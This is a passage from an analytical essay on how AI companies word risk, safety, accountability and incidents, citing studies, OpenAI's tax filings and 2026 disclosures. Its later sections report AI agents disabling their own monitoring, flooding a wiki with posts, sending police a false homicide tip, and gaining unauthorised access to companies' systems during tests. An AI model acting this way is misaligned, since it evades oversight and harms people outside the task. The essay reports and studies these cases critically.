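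The researchers acknowledge that this method depends on the reader's judgement. They give no counts, so a pattern they describe might appear in 60 documents or only a few. Most of their quotations from Google come from just two documents.

### Large risks and vague accountability

De and colleagues found that AI companies often stressed danger in public rather than playing it down, which suggests that they do not use language mainly to hide it. The companies warned of biased and false output, but also of bioweapons and "large-scale devastation through deliberate misuse". Google discussed deceptive alignment, in which a system recognises a conflict with human instructions and deliberately gets around its safeguards.

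In 2008 GM discouraged its engineers from writing "dangerous" or "serious". AI companies volunteer far more alarming words, perhaps partly because warning about future harm carries less legal risk. A GM engineer's memo could help someone who had been hurt in a GM car sue the company, whereas a warning that a future model might help terrorists is not an admission about a product people use today. A company can therefore be frank about a possible catastrophe and guarded about a present harm, so it matters which risks it names.

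De and colleagues cite critics who think talk of extreme scenarios distracts from misinformation, inequality and environmental damage. De and colleagues' own findings only partly support this criticism, because the companies also wrote about bias, misinformation and users who trust AI too much. A company that believes its systems could help someone build a bioweapon would also be wrong to leave that out for the sake of balance.

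De and colleagues' more persuasive finding is that the companies wrote at length about responsibility but left it much less clear who would face consequences after someone was hurt. The researchers distinguish responsibility, meaning duties to prevent harm, from accountability, meaning the obligation to explain and justify harm that has happened. The companies promised tests, committees and safeguards, and gave duties to governments, researchers and users as well.

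Suppose the maker of a companion chatbot announces that the company, doctors, regulators and users all share responsibility for healthy use. If a user stops seeing friends and falls ill, the family still does not know who must explain what happened. Bandura lists spreading responsibility over a group among the ways people avoid blaming themselves. But saying that responsibility is shared can also be accurate, since each party may have something useful to do, and a regulator can do things that a company cannot.

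The companies took some positions on accountability. Google advised governments to be cautious about new liability rules, because the wrong ones might "place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety". Anthropic urged governments to act promptly on AI but wanted rules to be no broader than necessary, or "as surgical as possible". These are arguments that readers can dispute, not euphemisms. The companies also supported enforceable rules that would make them publish their risk policies and test results.

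Google wrote that letting companies decide on some contentious uses of AI would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues interpret this as Google presenting such uses as exceptions so that it keeps its authority over everything else. They may be right, but if they treat even a conceded limit as a claim to power, it is hard to imagine what Google could have written that would count against their interpretation.

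### Safety as work that never ends

The companies presented safety as a never-ending process of testing, release and correction. OpenAI said it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training it, but also that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". That limit is its main argument for iterative deployment. Anthropic described its approach as "still evolving". De and colleagues think such statements create leeway for failure. A company that has already said nobody can foresee everything can present any accident as unforeseen.

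The statements are still true, and a company that claimed to have finished making its AI safe would be more worrying. Carmakers also discover faults after they sell a car. But "we keep learning" is compatible with any launch, while a promise not to release a model that fails a particular test could stop one. Some of the documents did set such limits. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk, for example, defined "Red Line Capabilities" and a series of safety levels.

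The companies often used comparisons to explain safety. Anthropic likened its evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests of new aircraft. Google pointed to how the world had handled genetic engineering, in vitro fertilisation and space exploration. OpenAI called the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test", because people saw either a reckless gamble or a chance to learn, depending on how they expected AI to develop.

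Google also used everyday examples to explain how a machine can meet its stated goal and still do the wrong thing. A cleaning robot told to remove visible dirt quickly might hide it under the carpet, and a robot barista told to deliver coffee fast might throw the cup. These examples explain the technical problem well, but the harms they describe are mild compared with what could go wrong.

The comparisons with nuclear power and aviation make AI sound dangerous but manageable. Much of that reassurance comes from regulators' power to close a nuclear plant or ground an aircraft. A reader who knows those industries may assume that someone outside an AI company has similar power over it, but whether anyone does depends on the law.

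### How seldom OpenAI writes "ethics"

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI had published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics", "ethical" or a related word, and 11 of those used such a word only once. The article with the highest concentration of these words announced a new compliance chief, whose previous job title at Uber had included one.

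In 2024, when these terms appeared most often, OpenAI's articles contained 687 mentions of "safe" or "safety", 386 of "risk" and seven of ethics words. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's talk of safety has displaced questions of justice and social benefit. They call this ethics-washing, in which a company treats ethics as a reputational asset rather than a constraint. The charge seems odd when OpenAI hardly uses the word "ethics", unless the company now uses "safety" to reassure people instead.

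But "safety" has a moral meaning that "retention" lacks. An employee who writes that a product is unsafe for children has named a harm and the people who would suffer it, so the scarcity of ethics words does not show moral muteness.

It could still matter that "safety" covers some moral questions better than others. The word obviously covers whether a model might help someone make a weapon, but less obviously whether a company may fairly train a model on artists' work or sell it to replace them. Staff worried about the latter might have to present their concern as a risk or a compliance matter, or might find that nobody is responsible for it. Participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study described a similar difficulty with concerns that fitted none of the reasons their product teams accepted.

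Word counts can also mislead. OpenAI's mentions of "policy" surged in 2017 and 2018, long before it wrote much about governance. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, a "policy" is the system's rule for choosing actions. Wilfley and colleagues noticed this technical use by checking neighbouring words, such as "gradient" in "policy gradient". The total for "safety" similarly includes the names of a board committee and of Safety Gym, a set of training environments. Totals also rise when a company publishes more.

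Ethics words appeared in 31 of OpenAI's 180 research publications, or about 17%, compared with under 4% of the web articles. Two of the three publications that used them most had co-authors from outside the company. OpenAI's writers may be tailoring their reasons to their readers, as Sonenshein's students did. But research papers also tend to be longer than announcements, so any word is more likely to appear in them.

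### The word "safely" in OpenAI's tax filings

US nonprofits describe their mission each year on a public tax form. Willison (2026) notes in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the tax authority can use this description to judge whether an organisation should keep its tax exemption. Willison extracted OpenAI's wording for every year from 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | What OpenAI wrote about safety | What else changed |
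|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | It wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" | First version |
| 2018–2019 | The same | OpenAI drops its wish to share its plans openly |
| 2020 | The same | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | Its goal is to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | "Most likely to benefit" becomes "benefits" |
| 2022–2023 | It will build AI that "safely benefits humanity", and the 2021 goal remains | Little else |
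| 2024 | Nothing | OpenAI drops "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |

The word "safely" first appeared in OpenAI's mission statement in the filing for 2022. OpenAI removed it in the filing for 2024, which left no reference to safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that every earlier filing contained the word, but the article's own list of yearly wordings shows that the filings for 2016 to 2021 did not. Those filings all mentioned "safe AI technology" instead. The title also counts six changes, but the nine filings contain six versions, which makes five changes.

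In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, OpenAI describes its mission only as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". But in the section on the year's activities, OpenAI still writes of the importance of building AI that "safely benefits humanity", and describes a new Safety and Security Committee and grants for safety research.

Sam Altman signed the form in November 2025, after a restructuring that left the nonprofit with a 26% stake in the business. Alnoor Ebrahim, a nonprofit scholar at Tufts University who first noticed the change, links it to the restructuring. According to Gioino, Ebrahim takes the change as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safe products.

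OpenAI says it rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence. "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal," it wrote when it announced the restructuring. On this account, safety is a means to the mission and does not have to appear in it. OpenAI's 2018 charter already defined the mission in almost the same words as the rephrased version, four years before "safely" appeared in the tax filings. The company may simply have changed its tax form to match the sentence it used everywhere else.

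The changed sentence in OpenAI's mission statement shows what the company told the tax authority, and therefore what others can hold it to. Ebrahim's better argument is that if neither the foundation nor the company mentions safety in its mission, it will be harder to hold their boards accountable for safety. Employees who object to an unsafe launch can also no longer quote the mission directly. They must argue that an unsafe system would not benefit humanity, and a colleague can reply that, on balance, it would.

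The removal of "safely" does not prove that anyone at OpenAI cares less about safety. The word was missing in 2021 and present in 2022, and nobody would conclude that the company started caring about safety between those years. Lawyers may have drafted the line without consulting any engineers. The latest revision also deleted nearly the whole statement, including a promise to distribute the benefits of AI widely, so "safely" may have been lost in a general shortening. Keeping it, however, would have added only one word. Only drafts or emails could show whether someone deliberately left it out.

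### What companies call an incident

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published several accounts of AI models acting in ways nobody had authorised. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) referred to "unwanted actions" and "novel failures" by a model that some staff had been using. OpenAI had paused access to the model and wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

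In October, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI had described two further cases. The company thought they could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for them. The same month, Anthropic reported "unintended" actions by its Claude models, in a document quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

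"Unwanted" and "unintended" describe the company's wishes. Both are presumably accurate, but GM did not intend its cars to stall either, and neither word shows who was affected or how badly. "Benign" is a stronger claim because it is a judgement of the behaviour itself, which is hard to make before the behaviour can be explained. OpenAI did admit that it could not explain the behaviour, so careful readers could discount the word.

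Philadelphia police, who received the false tip, chose different words. They said that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny. The headline of TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* applies "unacceptable" to the AI's behaviour instead, so reporters can also change the force of a quotation.

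The police and Anthropic differ more in whom they mention than in the facts. The police wrote about families, while Anthropic wrote about its model and the model's instructions. Anthropic used the word "unintended", but it was also quite specific about what happened. It quoted what the model had written and acknowledged that its own instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

A short name for an event can hide more than a mild adjective can. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed what it now calls the "wiki incident". Outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German website. Someone who hears only "wiki incident" cannot tell whether it involved one post or thousands, or who wrote them.

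OpenAI also said that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand", CTech reports. A plainer version would be that OpenAI should have told people and did not. The vaguer wording makes this omission sound like a procedure that was no longer broad enough, though it did not conceal the omission, since OpenAI admitted it.

### How Anthropic changed its description

Companies do not always choose the mildest name for a problem. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic wrote that the lengths to which one model went "fall short of ideal behavior", and it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

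Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) suggested that readers might have stronger words than Anthropic's for the events. Elsewhere in its post, Anthropic described the events plainly, using words such as "malicious", "malware" and "attack", and its language was mild only when it judged them.

In September, Anthropic changed that judgement after testing whether the models' stated beliefs explained what they did. It called the incidents serious and the models' actions "misaligned", and attributed the actions to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It explained that in July it had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" on that basis. Researchers who interview managers face the same problem with the reasons managers give.

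The July wording may have been an honest mistake made in haste, as Anthropic says. By Valukas's account, GM engineers made a similar mistake when they chose the label "customer convenience" because they misunderstood the fault. GM kept its label for years, while Anthropic published a correction within about two months. By then, news reports had repeated the July wording, and some of their readers will never have seen the correction.

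Which description is harsher also depends on whether the reader is judging Anthropic or Claude. An operational failure is the fault of the people who set up the tests, and in July Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". "Reckless" describes the model. A reader of the September assessment could therefore think worse of Claude and better of Anthropic, although Anthropic trained Claude. The company did look for causes in its own training, and it acknowledged that its tests before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

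Plain language doesn't make up for missing facts, either. A follow-up letter from the office of US Representative Casar lists questions about the July incidents that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether it could now affirm that there had been only three. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in its September assessment.

### Terms with two meanings

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) criticise the term "misaligned" in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. They write that developers of older AI systems, which followed explicit logical rules, would have called unintended behaviour a bug. They argue that many AI terms combine a rich everyday meaning with a much narrower technical one.

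| Term | What the public is likely to understand | What engineers may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A vivid false perception | Text that is statistically likely but false |
| Reasoning | Thinking a problem through | Writing intermediate text before the answer |
| Agent | Someone who deliberates and acts independently | A program that maps inputs to outputs, often in a loop |
| Alignment | Moral harmony with human values | Success on a narrow substitute, such as learned preferences |

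Speakers can attract attention with a term's everyday meaning, then retreat to its technical one when challenged. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", and think it feeds both hype and panic about AI. Unlike a euphemism, which plays down an act, glosslighting usually makes a system look more capable.

The word "alignment" matters most for talk of risk. Suppose a company announces that it has aligned its new model. A legislator may understand that the model shares human values, while the engineers mean that it scored well on a particular measure. The legislator would then feel safer than the evidence warrants, even though nobody had said anything false. The ordinary meaning of "agent" could similarly affect whom people blame. People normally hold agents responsible for what they do, so when an AI agent fails, they may give less thought to the company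 that decided to release it.

According to LaCroix and colleagues, speakers can glosslight without meaning to, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable. LaCroix and colleagues therefore don't have to guess at speakers' motives, which has been a constant difficulty in research on muteness and fading. But this also makes the accusation very easy to make, since almost any word borrowed from ordinary life will mislead somebody. Their evidence is mainly examples, headlines and other scholars' arguments, and they did not test how readers understand the terms. Researchers could test this by giving people versions of the same incident report that use "misaligned", "faulty" or "reckless", much as Walker and colleagues varied the names of acts.

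LaCroix and colleagues recommend literal language. They cite a 1970s proposal by Drew McDermott, a critic of wishful naming in AI. He suggested that a programmer should give part of a program a meaningless label such as G0034, rather than UNDERSTAND, and then see whether anyone is convinced that it understands anything.

A literal-sounding term is not always more informative. "Bug" suggests an error that a programmer can find and correct, but when Anthropic searched its training for the cause of its models' biased reasoning, it did not find a single root cause. "Misaligned" does not imply an easy repair. Anthropic also explained "biased reasoning" as interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify one's actions, but it did not explain how far behaviour can "fall short of ideal" before it becomes unacceptable.

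### The language of care

In July 2026, Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney, who work in AI ethics, Scottish social care and technology for caregivers, published *AI companies are adopting 'care language'*. They observe that Anthropic wants Claude to show genuine care and attend to users' wellbeing, and that other companies are building "digital companions" and "wellbeing assistants". They fear "care-washing", in which such words make a product seem ethical while it mainly serves the company. They argue that companies want people to keep using their products, but that discouraging use is often more caring.

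For example, suppose the maker of the companion chatbot promises that it cares about every user. The product manager with the dependence data could quote that promise and argue that a caring product would sometimes tell people to log off and see a friend. But the director might think that a product built to care for people can hardly be harming them, and approve the feature.

Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues also worry that if people accept that software can care, they may come to expect less human company for old or ill people. Another worry is that technology companies may take on the moral authority of caregivers, many of them women whose work society undervalues, without doing anything for those caregivers. They concede that the attention could make care work more visible.

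The essay is an argument, not a study, and it gives no example of a company using the language of care to hide a known harm. Its most practical advice is to name specific risks, such as products designed to create dependency. If the chatbot company published the rate of dependence among its users alongside its promise to care, outsiders could check the promise against that rate.

### Why public texts are poor evidence of internal talk

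Public documents are for outsiders, and the writers' colleagues often edit them before release. Staff at Ford and GM kept "problem" and "stall" out of public documents but used them in internal files and drafts. So a company's public documents can be mild even when its staff speak plainly to each other.

A company can publish warnings about catastrophe while its ethics staff, like those Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, are listened to only when they talk about product quality or the law.

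Companies also revise what they have published. Wilfley and colleagues found from archived copies that OpenAI first filed a 2023 article on its plans for advanced AI under "Safety & Alignment" and later under "Safety" alone. Researchers who collect text from a company's website today may therefore be studying later edits as well as the original wording.

De and colleagues acknowledge that they saw no internal documents, and they recommend that others observe developers inside these companies. Wilfley and colleagues are less cautious, concluding from public texts alone that OpenAI's language has a significant effect on its internal design work and priorities.

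Another unanswered question in the letter from the Office of Rep. Casar is whether anyone inside or outside Anthropic had warned the company of such an incident, which is close to asking what staff noticed beforehand. If an employee gave a plain warning and managers ignored it, the problem was what Bird calls deafness. If the employee thought people could be hurt but wrote only of "evaluation quality", the problem was muteness. If nobody noticed anything, it could have been ethical fading, or a fault that few people would have foreseen.

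Anthropic has engaged METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, to investigate the incidents. Anthropic says its staff may share confidential information with METR. This access could give better evidence of internal talk than any published document, provided METR asks what employees said to one another as well as what the models did.
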